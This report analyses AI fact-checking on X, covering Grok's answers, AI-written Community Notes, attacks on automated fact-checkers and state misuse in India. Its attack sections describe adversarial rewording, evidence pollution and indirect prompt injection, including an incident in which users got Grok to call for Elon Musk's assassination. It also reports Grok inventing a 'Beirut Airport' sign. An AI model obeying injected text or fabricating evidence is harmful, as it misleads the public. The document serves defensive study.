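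Volunteers had written notes on 15.6% of the questioned posts, but only 3.3% had a displayed note. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which typically answered in about a minute. In the earlier multilingual sample, someone had asked Grok first about 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a displayed note. Grok's answer is the only one readers will get on most questioned posts, and the first they will get on nearly all of them.

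But most of the answers were hard to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no support. Readers who get no source lack the evidence that helps reviewers catch a model's mistakes.

### Mistakes in breaking news

During the first days of the Israel–Iran war in June 2025, Grok published about 130,000 posts on the conflict, nearly half of them about misinformation and verification. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) closely examines one case, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, that got more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it dared users to ask Grok whether it was real. They asked 353 times and got 312 answers.

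Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's answers described the video as showing damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Some answers contradicted each other within the same minute. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok cited a sign reading "Beirut Airport" that wasn't in the video. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its appearance, and cited it 67 times when calling the video inauthentic. A few answers still called the video real.

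A reader who asks once can't see this inconsistency. If each answer had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, a reader who asked three times would get conflicting answers about 64% of the time, and could at least see that Grok's answers were unreliable.

Accurate news reports contributed to some of the mistakes. Grok called another AI-generated video, of collapsing buildings, real because CBS News, CNN and *Newsweek* were reporting Iranian strikes on Tel Aviv. The strikes had happened, but the reports weren't evidence that the video was authentic. Grok did better on a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. In the more than 170 answers DFRLab examined, it consistently replied that it couldn't verify the claim.

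Full Fact reported a longer test in August 2026. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In five months they found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after, counting a mistake once even if several chatbots made it. Most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. Grok misidentified 2022 footage of a fire in Saudi Arabia as a fire in Tel Aviv.

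The second round of questions shows how much the chatbots depend on fact-checkers. Once the article on the Ryanair picture was online, every chatbot that had been wrong about the picture answered correctly. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

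Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so its 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. OpenAI and Google also objected to the method. Full Fact used the companies' developer interfaces instead of the consumer apps, two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, and OpenAI noted that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images. The objections are fair, since a model that can't open a link may be guessing. Google added that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it repeated the test. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when articles debunking the claims were already online, so we can't infer from it what the website would have answered on the first day.

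### Why averages and breaking-news tests differ

In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) strongly advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news. He lists false answers it gave about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran, but also cites research suggesting that Grok's verdicts may be "more right than wrong at scale". These findings can both be true because they are based on different claims.

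Of the answered questions that Wack and Warren collected, 89.8% were about whether a statement was true and only about 5% about whether an image or video was authentic. Pictures and videos account for 32 of Full Fact's 39 errors. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of statements and 50% of pictures. With 5% pictures, it would score

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 88%

In a test with 80% pictures, the same chatbot would score

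0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 58%

The mix of true and false claims also affects how accurate a chatbot appears. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that turn out to be false, while about half of the posts that readers question seem to be true. A chatbot that accepts claims too readily will therefore score higher on readers' questions than on fact-checkers' claims. If it labels 95% of true claims correctly but only 70% of false ones, it will be right 82.5% of the time on an even mix and 70% of the time on false claims alone.

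Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that chatbots could do worse on breaking news than in the evaluation it describes, where most of the claims were older than the test. Older claims often have a fact-check that the chatbot can find, but in the first hours of a war there may be none, and fakes are plentiful. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the volume and reach of manipulated content were far greater in that year's war with Iran than in earlier conflicts.

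An average over posts counts each post once, regardless of how many people saw it. The airport video had 6.8 million views, but it would count as one error among thousands of posts. Anyone choosing a chatbot for the public should therefore want to know at least its accuracy on a random sample of readers' questions and its accuracy on widely seen claims in the hours before a fact-check exists. The second test has to happen during those hours, as Full Fact's did, because the chatbot could find the answer in later articles.

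### Fewer notes after Grok's launch

Volunteers did less work on Community Notes after Grok launched on X. In a working paper described by the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected the trend from the three months before the launch and compared it with activity in the next three months. The numbers of requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings were all significantly lower than projected. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes. They speculate that people may use chatbots instead of Community Notes, but state that their data provide no evidence of cause.

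The idea is plausible, because someone who gets an answer in a minute has less reason to request a note and wait most of a day. The projection also accounts for a steady decline that had already begun. But the baseline is only three months long and includes a change of president in the United States. If political arguments led to unusually many notes that winter, some of the later fall was a return to normal.

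Community Notes also had older problems. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), in a version updated with data to June 2026, analyses 2.75 million notes. The share of notes rated helpful, and so displayed, has broadly fallen since May 2024, ten months before Grok began answering questions under posts. Only about one note in ten is ever displayed. New note writers are also less likely than before to write a second note within four months. The researchers found no clear effect of rejection on whether people continued when they compared writers whose first note had just reached the score for display with those whose note had just missed it.

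Bobek and colleagues found that the number of questions users asked Grok about a post didn't predict whether the post later got a displayed note, so volunteers don't seem to skip a post because Grok has answered. Grok could still have a wider effect if people lose interest in the programme as a whole. X introduced Grok across the platform at once, so there is no similar group of users without it for comparison. Grok probably reduced the demand for notes somewhat, but nobody can say how much of the decline it caused.

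### Notes that AI writes and people rate

X responded to the shortage of Community Notes by letting AI write them. Outside developers and X itself have run these AI writers since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme, describes the process. An AI writer receives a feed of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok. It searches for evidence and submits a note with its sources. X shows the note to raters, labelled as AI-written, and their ratings determine whether the public sees it, under the same rule that applies to human notes.

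A new writer has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. For instance, at least 95% must contain working links. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number that had a fair chance of being rated. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

AI writers were producing most of the visible notes within nine months. The figures below come from Indicator and, for June, from Miller and colleagues.

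| Period | Writers counted | Share of displayed notes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All AI writers | 11% |
| Early January 2026 | All AI writers | about 18% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI writers | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | X's own Community Writer | 52% |

Community Writer is X's own system and runs under several account names. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Outsiders can still compete, but a feature that X introduced as the work of its users now depends heavily on X's own software.

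The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a person, and 30% had none proposed by AI. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI adds to what people write. Their figures also suggest that people now write fewer of the displayed notes than before. For every 100 notes displayed each day before, 186 are displayed now. If people wrote at most 48% of those, as in June, they wrote at most 89, a fall of at least 11%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months. A volunteer who finds a good AI note already in place also has no reason to write another.

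An earlier study, *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) by the American think tank R Street, found no such displacement. From September 2025 to March 2026, people proposed a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. AI wrote only 7.4% of all notes in that period, so the study predates most of the growth in AI-written notes.

### Are the AI notes any good?

In R Street's data, 18.0% of AI notes were displayed, compared with 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker (2026) got the opposite result in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, for which they ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Of its 1,614 notes, 13.07% were displayed, compared with 18.02% of 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

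The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. R Street compared all notes on all posts, but AI writers worked only on posts that users had already questioned, while volunteers wrote about any post they liked. Also, 17.6% of the volunteers' notes defended a post as not misleading, and X doesn't display those notes. Leaving them out raises the human rate only to about 11%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

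Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but people could start writing earlier. X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had questioned it, and where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and the scoring formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings, and the median AI note had 22.

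To get around this, Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Among raters in the political centre, human notes averaged about 0.79 and AI notes averaged about 0.10 higher. The advantage was similar on the left but nearly disappeared on the right. Among people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes again scored higher, though they didn't qualify for display significantly more often. Raters found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. But on posts about AI-generated content, the AI writer had little or no advantage, which is consistent with chatbots' trouble with fake pictures.

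All these results measure approval, and a popular note can still be wrong. X trains Community Writer on what raters previously found helpful, filters out drafts they would probably reject, and deletes submitted notes after as few as three ratings if the early ratings are poor. This saves volunteers' time. In June, the system produced 52% of displayed notes from 22% of all ratings. But it also means the system is optimised for the same score X uses to judge it. Medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% accurate, but that study appeared in 2024, before AI could write notes.

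A false note can do damage before raters have finished assessing it. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote a false note about the No Kings protests against President Trump, and that people shared screenshots of it while it was still collecting ratings. X could reduce this risk by labelling notes that are still being rated so that the label is clear in any screenshot.

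Accurate notes can also be delayed or never appear. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, built an AI writer for the 2026 American midterm elections and approves each note herself before it goes to the raters. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so her software often has to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official has published. On election day, officials may be too busy to publish anything. When a rumour spread that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, people and AI writers both submitted corrections, but none won enough agreement across political lines to appear.

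X is also testing closer cooperation between volunteers and a language model, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). An experienced volunteer flags a post, the model drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. The model can then revise the note. A suggested change can include information that a rating of "not helpful" can't, such as when someone recognises the street in a video and points out that it is the wrong city.

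Human raters matter more because the other parts of the system now depend on one another. Readers' questions to Grok help determine which posts AI writers see. Community Writer drafts its notes with two versions of Grok, and when a reader later asks about the post, Grok may cite the displayed note as evidence. If Grok misreads a video and the raters miss the mistake, the note and Grok's answer will agree, but their agreement won't be independent evidence that either is correct. Because X publishes its notes and ratings, outsiders could estimate how often this happens by having fact-checkers review a random sample of displayed AI notes without knowing who wrote them.

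## Protecting the system from people who want a false verdict

An advertiser may want a fact-checking system to endorse a rumour, and a government may want it to reject a true report. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey of the research, sorts attacks by whether they manipulate the claim, the evidence, or both. The survey lists 53 attacks, fewer than a quarter of which have a known defence, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026). Outsiders can also hide instructions in the material that the system reads, or send fact-checkers more fakes than they can handle, while a dishonest operator can produce a false verdict without any of these methods.

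### Rewording a claim until the system calls it true

Yajima and colleagues, of Fujitsu and a Japanese security institute, describe a simple way to misuse a fact-checking system. Someone who earns money from advertising invents a story that yesterday's earthquake was artificial. The system rates it false, so he keeps changing a few words and resubmitting it until one version is rated "true". He then posts that verdict as an endorsement and leaves out the others.

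A June 2026 taxonomy of 32 risks breaks such cases into three stages. A risk factor, such as malicious input, leads to a hazardous situation, such as a wrong verdict, which leads to harm.

| Stage | Risks in normal use | Risks under attack | Example under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | 4 | 3 | Someone tampers with the evidence |
| Hazardous situation | 4 | 4 | The system gives a wrong verdict |
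| Harm | 9 | 8 | The verdict helps to spread a rumour |

Yajima and colleagues applied this list to DEFAME, an open-source system in which a language model chooses tools such as web search and reverse image search. They drew a diagram of how data moves between DEFAME, its users and outside services, then considered which risks arise at each point. They found risk factors both inside DEFAME and in the search engines and models it relies on. Most of the harm happens outside these systems, when users post verdicts on social media. STRIDE, a standard computer security checklist, covers threats such as tampering but not the spread of rumours or defamation. The assessment included no actual attacks and no estimates of likelihood, so an operator can't use it to decide which risks to deal with first.

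The arithmetic of repeated submission looks alarming. If a system wrongly accepts a false claim in 3% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.97^*n*

A system that is right 97% of the time would still have a 78% chance of giving an attacker the false verdict he wants at least once in 50 independent attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, however, because they concern the same claim and mostly lead to the same evidence. Suppose the system never accepts 90% of false claims, however they are worded, and accepts the other 10% in three attempts out of ten. Its average error rate is still 3%, but 50 attempts per claim would now succeed for only about 10% of false claims. But an attacker who reads each explanation can learn which wording confuses the system, making later attempts more likely to succeed.

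*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning. A language model reworded 1,642 real claims, about half of them true, to make them harder to search for or reason about. After each attempt, it used the verdict and explanation from a stand-in fact-checker, built on a version of GPT-4o with web search, to revise the wording. The researchers then tried the results on three other systems.

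| System | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy on reworded claims | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% |

Older methods that misspell words or swap in similar-looking characters never succeeded on more than 12.1% of claims. The 31.4% for DEFAME includes true claims that the system came to reject, so it is not the share of false claims the system would endorse. More rounds of rewording helped less and less, and the attack still failed on most claims, which suggests that for some claims almost no rewording would change the verdict.

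The attacker also has to preserve the claim's meaning. When Ou and colleagues switched off their program's check for this, 43.3% of verdicts on the stand-in system changed, but only 23.1% of the attacks counted as successful. Many of the other rewordings no longer made the same claim. A convoluted, heavily qualified sentence is also a poor way to spread a rumour, unless the attacker crops it out of a screenshot of the verdict.

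These are laboratory results from models that are no longer current, and the earthquake story is hypothetical. But chatbots do give contradictory answers in practice. Anyone who wanted an endorsement of the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport could probably have got one by asking Grok a few times.

### Making extra attempts less useful

An operator can cache each verdict and return it whenever claim-matching software recognises a reworded version of the same claim. If the software recognises nine out of ten rewordings, 50 attempts produce only about six new verdicts, and the attacker's chance of getting a false one drops from 78% to about 17%. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the attacker's true chance is probably higher than 17% because a wording that confuses the search may also confuse the matching.

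Storing and reusing verdicts makes the system faster and cheaper, but a wrong verdict then reaches everyone who asks about the same claim. Stored verdicts also go out of date. If verdicts on breaking news expire every hour, an attacker gets 24 new attempts a day. At a 3% error rate, that gives a 52% chance of getting at least one wrong verdict. The operator could instead keep a "false" verdict in place until a person has reviewed any change to "true", but readers would then wait longer to learn that a rumour had turned out to be true.

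Limiting queries is simpler. With five attempts, an attacker's chance of success is only 14%. But attackers can open more accounts, or practise on another system, as Ou and colleagues did, and submit only the finished wording. A strict limit would also stop a journalist who needs to check 30 claims during a flood. Verified newsrooms could have a higher limit, but verifying them takes staff time, and the arrangement favours organisations the operator already knows. Yajima and colleagues suggest terms of use that let the operator ban attackers, which would at least force them to open new accounts.

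A dated public record would make a lucky verdict less useful. Each verdict would have its own page with the exact wording, the time, the evidence and the verdicts on similar wordings. Anyone who read the earthquake post could then see that the system had rejected 49 versions of the claim and accepted one. The record would also expose forged screenshots, which take less effort than 50 attempts. Few readers would look up a verdict, but a platform could do it automatically and show the current verdict beside the screenshot. The main drawback is that people may not want their questions published. The operator could leave out users' names and publish only the verdicts that someone chooses to share, but then the 49 rejections might stay hidden. The operator should at least publish the number of earlier verdicts on the same claim.

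The system can also restate each claim in plain words before checking it, and show that version with the verdict. This removes much of the confusing wording and shows readers what the system judged. Restating the claim requires one more request to a model and may drop an important qualification. Ou and colleagues recommend similar checks on the search queries and the evidence, as well as training models on pairs of original and reworded claims.

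### Planting evidence for the search to find

An attacker who can't fool the system with wording can try evidence pollution, which means publishing false material for the system to find and rely on as evidence. The amount needed depends on how much honest coverage there is.

Consider a system that accepts a claim when a share *t* of the documents it finds support it. If *H* honest pages discuss a false claim and none supports it, the attacker needs at least

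*tH* / (1 − *t*)

planted pages, and always at least one.

| Honest pages found | Planted pages needed at a 25% threshold | At a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 |
| 40 | 14 | 120 |

A low threshold for confirming a claim helps the system recognise true claims but makes it easier to manipulate. When nobody else has written about a claim, a single page is enough to produce a false verdict, whatever the threshold. The operator can require a minimum number of independent sources, but this leaves true stories with only one source unconfirmed. Grouping copied articles by origin also helps, but it takes extra processing and may wrongly merge separate reports of the same press conference.

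Qazi and colleagues tested planted evidence on two collections of claims and news reports. For each claim used in training, a language model wrote five false but fluent sentences meant to push the verdict towards a particular wrong label. For the true claim that Amazon had asked the public to help pay for contractors' sick leave, one sentence cited an invented denial from the company.

In the collection with three possible verdicts, the planted sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence and reduced F1 by at most 15.2%. In the collection with six, they made up 7.4% and reduced F1 by up to 46.9%, from 0.280 to 0.148. The model had written the planted sentences to resemble the claims, so they made up a larger share of the sentences that the search retrieved, up to 35.2%.

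These results are weaker evidence about live web searches than they appear. The researchers planted sentences only in the training evidence and tested the system on clean evidence, so they measured how false evidence corrupts what a model learns, not what happens when a trained model reads a false page. The system with six verdicts also performed poorly even without the planted sentences. And on the open web, an attacker must get pages into the search results, whereas these researchers could put sentences straight into the collection. However, Qazi and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could insert material into widely used datasets for less than $60.

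The same researchers built a filter, GLAD, which compares the 20 retrieved sentences with one another and discards the ten that differ most in meaning and vocabulary. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences and recovered 73% to 80% of the lost F1 in the collection with six verdicts. An earlier filter, whose developers had reported 94% detection against cruder attacks, caught only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences.

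GLAD makes no extra requests to a model, and on clean evidence it changed F1 by no more than 0.012. But Qazi and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works. GLAD also assumes that false evidence stands out from the rest. In the port fire example, such a filter would probably keep the eight copies of one mistaken report and discard the reports from the two reporters at the harbour. The system should therefore group copies before it looks for outliers.

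### Warning the model about its sources

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) tested how easily 19 models accept a false document when they see nothing else. He wrote 60 scenarios with the help of a language model, ten each about charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. In each, a research assistant had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Each model included between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents.

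He then added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both.

| Documents passed on | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The source warning worked better than the refutation for all 19 models. A fact-checking system should therefore give the model the name of a page's publisher as well as its text. Larger models were no more resistant to false documents, and within several families, including Claude and Llama, smaller models passed on fewer of them.

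The test shows how well such warnings could work at best, because Schlichtkrull wrote them in advance and they were always right. A real system would have to identify unreliable sources itself, and he notes that the best fact-checking systems of 2024 verified only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly. The scenarios also contained no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

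Schlichtkrull acknowledges that checking sources takes time and money, and proposes doing it only for claims where a mistake would matter. Source ratings can also reduce coverage, because a system that distrusts unknown publishers will reject accurate reports from a new local website along with planted ones. The system could instead label reports from unknown publishers "unconfirmed" and pass them to a person.

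### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of evidence pollution outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are awkward to use and attract few readers, so the organisation suggested that they might be intended for software that gathers text for AI models rather than for people.

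NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, using a neutral, a leading and a malicious question for each claim. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of the 450 answers and refuted them in about 48%. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their own audit of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the information was disputed. The references mostly appeared when the question was about a topic reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in coverage, known as data voids, explained most cases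 better than successful manipulation of the chatbots.

Much of the difference between 33% and 5% probably comes from the questions. Two of NewsGuard's three wordings either assumed that the claim was true or asked for help in spreading it, so its figure shows how chatbots respond under pressure more than what an ordinary reader would see. But the second audit was small and its result also depends on the topics chosen, so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots.

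The explanation based on gaps fits Full Fact's test, in which one article was enough to correct the chatbots about the fake Ryanair picture. If the volume of false articles were decisive, one new article would have made little difference. But the picture did not come from the Pravda network, so the test supports the explanation only indirectly.

Attackers can still use gaps in coverage. The network's operators could choose obscure subjects or small languages where they face no competition, and every new rumour begins with no reliable coverage. The two explanations therefore differ more over what the network has achieved so far than over whether planting evidence can work.

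The two possible problems, the volume of the network's articles and gaps in reliable coverage, suggest different defences. If volume is the problem, the operator should block the network's sites. This is quick and cheap, but the list goes out of date whenever a new site appears, and the system can no longer cite the sites to show where a story came from. If gaps are the problem, blocking leaves the system with no evidence, and it must be able to report that. Fact-checkers can then help by publishing short checks early, especially in languages with few reliable sources, although this leaves them less time for other claims.

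### Instructions hidden in what the system reads

A planted page can also contain instructions to the language model, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The model receives its operator's instructions and the page's text as one stream of words, so it may follow a command in the page as if it came from the operator. Schlichtkrull uses two invented ticket sellers to show how this differs from planted evidence. One writes on its website that the software should ignore cheaper competitors, and the other falsely promises a 90% refund. A filter that looks for commands might catch the first seller but not the second, whose page contains only a false statement.

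Text from unexpected places can end up in a chatbot's answers. In August 2026, users of X got Grok to baselessly accuse Elon Musk of a serious crime and call for his assassination. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian account from 14 August, cites the American technology site Futurism, which reported that users had made the chatbot repeat provocative statements from their own profiles. IBTimes UK described the same method and dated the posts to Tuesday, 11 August.

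The explanation that the incident was a prompt injection came from Grok, when users asked it about its posts. A chatbot can produce a plausible account of its mistake without any record of what caused it, so Grok's answer is weak evidence, though some coverage treats the explanation as established, such as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The users also openly asked Grok to repeat the text, whereas in a typical indirect injection the person asking doesn't know that the instructions are there.

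The incident shows that profile text could affect Grok's answers, though it is not a documented attack on a fact-check. If Grok also reads the profile of the person whose post it is checking, that person could put instructions there to try to get a false verdict when someone else asks whether the post is true.

The operator can reduce this risk by giving the model only the text it needs. Leaving out profiles does not slow the check, but the model may then miss that an account is a parody. The operator can also have a separate model, which cannot search, post or change the final verdict, read each page and return only a quotation and a label such as "supports" or "contradicts". A hidden instruction could then corrupt the label for one page, but not take over the whole check. This method requires a separate model request for every page and makes it harder to combine facts from several pages.

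A filter can also remove passages that look like commands, but it would sometimes remove legitimate evidence, such as a news article that quotes the instructions used in an attack. The system should therefore show a reviewer what it removed. Qazi and colleagues point out that stronger models might be better at detecting a false passage by comparing it with many others, but may also be more likely to follow a hidden instruction because they follow instructions well in general.

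### Flooding fact-checkers with fakes

Attackers can also target the people who use the software instead of the software itself. In June 2024, the Finnish research company CheckFirst and Reset Tech, which investigates online harms, described such a campaign, which they called Operation Overload. Pro-Russian accounts emailed newsrooms and tagged them in posts on X, asking them to verify stories that the campaign had invented. The campaign contacted more than 800 organisations.

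The campaign grew as AI tools made fakes easier to produce. In a follow-up report in 2025, the researchers counted 230 separate pieces of content between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. Operation Overload is well documented, unlike the repeated rewording of claims, but these counts cover only what the campaign sent and don't show how many hours fact-checkers lost.

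Suppose a team receives 60 genuine tips a week and can check 20 of them. A campaign then adds 140 fake ones. If sorting each fake takes three minutes, the team loses seven hours, enough for about three and a half checks at 120 minutes each. If the team can't tell the fake tips from the genuine ones and chooses at random, it loses much more, because only six of its 20 checks will be of genuine tips and the other 14 will be of fakes.

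Software can help fact-checkers handle campaigns for a false verdict because these campaigns reuse material. Claim matching and image searches can group requests that share a picture, a phrase or a sender, so a fact-checker can deal with the whole group at once. Newsrooms can also share lists of known fakes. However, a reader who innocently forwards one of these fakes may get no reply, and a genuine tip that resembles the campaign's material may be overlooked. A team can reduce these errors by reading a random sample of the requests the software sets aside.

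A newsroom might instead let an AI agent like Caulfield's check everything. That would save staff time, but the attacker could run up the newsroom's computing bill. At an assumed 20 cents per check, 10,000 fakes would cost $2,000, unless the software recognised most of them as repeats. The newsroom would also need a spending limit, and if a flood of fakes reached that limit, it would delay checks of genuine claims.

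Publishing every result could also help the campaign by publicising its fakes. But if fact-checkers stay silent, as some do, a chatbot asked about the story may find only the campaign's version. A newsroom could put a short, dated check in an archive that search engines can read, without promoting it on its front page or on social media. It would write a full article only if people outside the campaign began to share the story.

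## Preventing misuse by those who run the system

The owner of a fact-checking system can misuse it without tricking it, by changing its instructions, choosing its sources, deciding which claims it checks, or automatically removing posts it rates "false". Researchers disagree about whether such abuse is a risk of automated fact-checking.

Yajima and colleagues adapted their list of risks from a general one for generative AI, but excluded "illegal surveillance and censorship" as unrelated, without giving a reason. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warned that misuse by a model's owner could distort what a platform removes. Warren and colleagues ended their interview study by suggesting that fully automated systems may be easier to subvert "as political winds shift". Both warnings are brief, and neither team tested them.

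Part of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the system. The Fujitsu list includes verdicts that favour particular people or groups, but omits what a government might do with them. Most researchers have not considered who would own the system. In the 100 papers that Schlichtkrull and colleagues coded, only 10.2% of the clear accounts of how people would use the software, and 2.8% of the vague ones, mentioned its owner.

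### A government that checks claims about itself

In April 2023, India's government changed its internet rules to give an official fact-check unit legal force. According to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*, platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that the unit identified as "fake, false or misleading". A platform that ignored the unit could lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for users' posts. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) objected that the unit would operate under the same government and probably consist entirely of its appointees.

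The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, where the first two judges disagreed. Bawa (2026), in *'Important Issue'*, reports that Justice Gokhale thought the fear of a biased unit was unfounded and saw no restriction on free speech. Justice Patel held that the rule infringed fundamental rights, partly because it treated online content differently from print. A third judge sided with Patel, finding that the rule was disproportionate and violated the rights to equality and free speech. The court formally struck it down by two to one in September 2024 (Bar and Bench, *Bombay High Court strikes down IT Rules amendments of 2023 as unconstitutional*). The Supreme Court had already suspended the unit's new powers that March, one day after the government activated them (JURIST, *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid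 free speech concerns*, 2024).

The government appealed, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the Bombay ruling in the meantime. According to The Wire, when the other side asked who decides what is fake, the government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake".

The unit still publishes verdicts, but they lack the legal force that the 2023 rule gave them. It belongs to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, and deals only with claims about the central government. According to the Press Information Bureau (2026), the public sent the unit about 279,000 requests between April 2020 and August 2026. The unit set aside 198,709 of them, or 71%, because they were not about the central government.

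In August 2026, the unit judged a claim about the government's own content blocking. An article had said that Meta was blocking content automatically to meet a government deadline, and that blocks had surged during protests in Delhi. The unit called the article misleading, according to the state broadcaster's report *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (News On AIR, 2026). By November, Meta had disclosed a very large rise in automated blocking in India. Its half-yearly figures can't show whether blocks surged during the protests, so the article may have been wrong about that. But a reader who relied on the unit would have thought there was little to worry about.

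A unit of this kind can mislead people even if all its verdicts are right. Suppose 100 damaging claims about a ministry are circulating, 60 of them false and 40 true. If the unit publishes verdicts only on the 60 false ones, its accuracy is 100%, but the public does not learn from it that the other 40 are true.

### One order, many copies

In India, automated blocking begins after an official has decided that a post is unlawful. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026), a critical commentary, describes the process. Since 2023, many national and state agencies, including the police, have been able to send platforms takedown notices. In February 2026, the government cut the deadline for complying from 36 hours to three. It also required large platforms to use automated tools to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they had already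 removed under such a notice. A platform that fails to do so may lose its safe harbour.

Vengattil and Kalra (2026), in *What is Modi’s automated takedown law*, describe how a single takedown order now starts a search for copies. The search uses matching, like the software that looks for repeats of a checked claim, but here a match leads to removal.

| Meta's restrictions in India under local law | Items |
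|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 41,357 |
| January to June 2026 | 5.44 million |

Meta attributes the increase to automatic detection of identical copies and says that formal orders did not rise to match. *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026) reports that agencies sent about 298,000 links to all platforms combined between March and July 2026, and that 82% came from state authorities.

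At this scale, a low error rate still affects many people. If only 1% of the 5.44 million restrictions were mistakes, Meta would have wrongly blocked 54,400 items in six months.

The youth wing of the opposition Congress party says that mistakes are common. In November 2026, its social media chief asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the matching rule. His list of blocked posts included birthday wishes, a wedding invitation and tributes to a former prime minister. Webindia123's *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision* (2026) reports that he claims the posts had only the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, in common, and that Meta used these as keywords. Meta says its software blocks only exact copies. Both accounts could be partly true. If an official ordered the removal of a post containing a widely used picture of Gandhi, software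 that matched the picture alone would also block a birthday greeting that used it. But that would not explain why party workers' own snapshots with him were blocked. The court has yet to rule.

In August the government asked Meta to have people review takedowns, warning that removal by keyword can catch legitimate posts (Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026)). But a three-hour deadline leaves little time for review, since a single fact-check often takes days.

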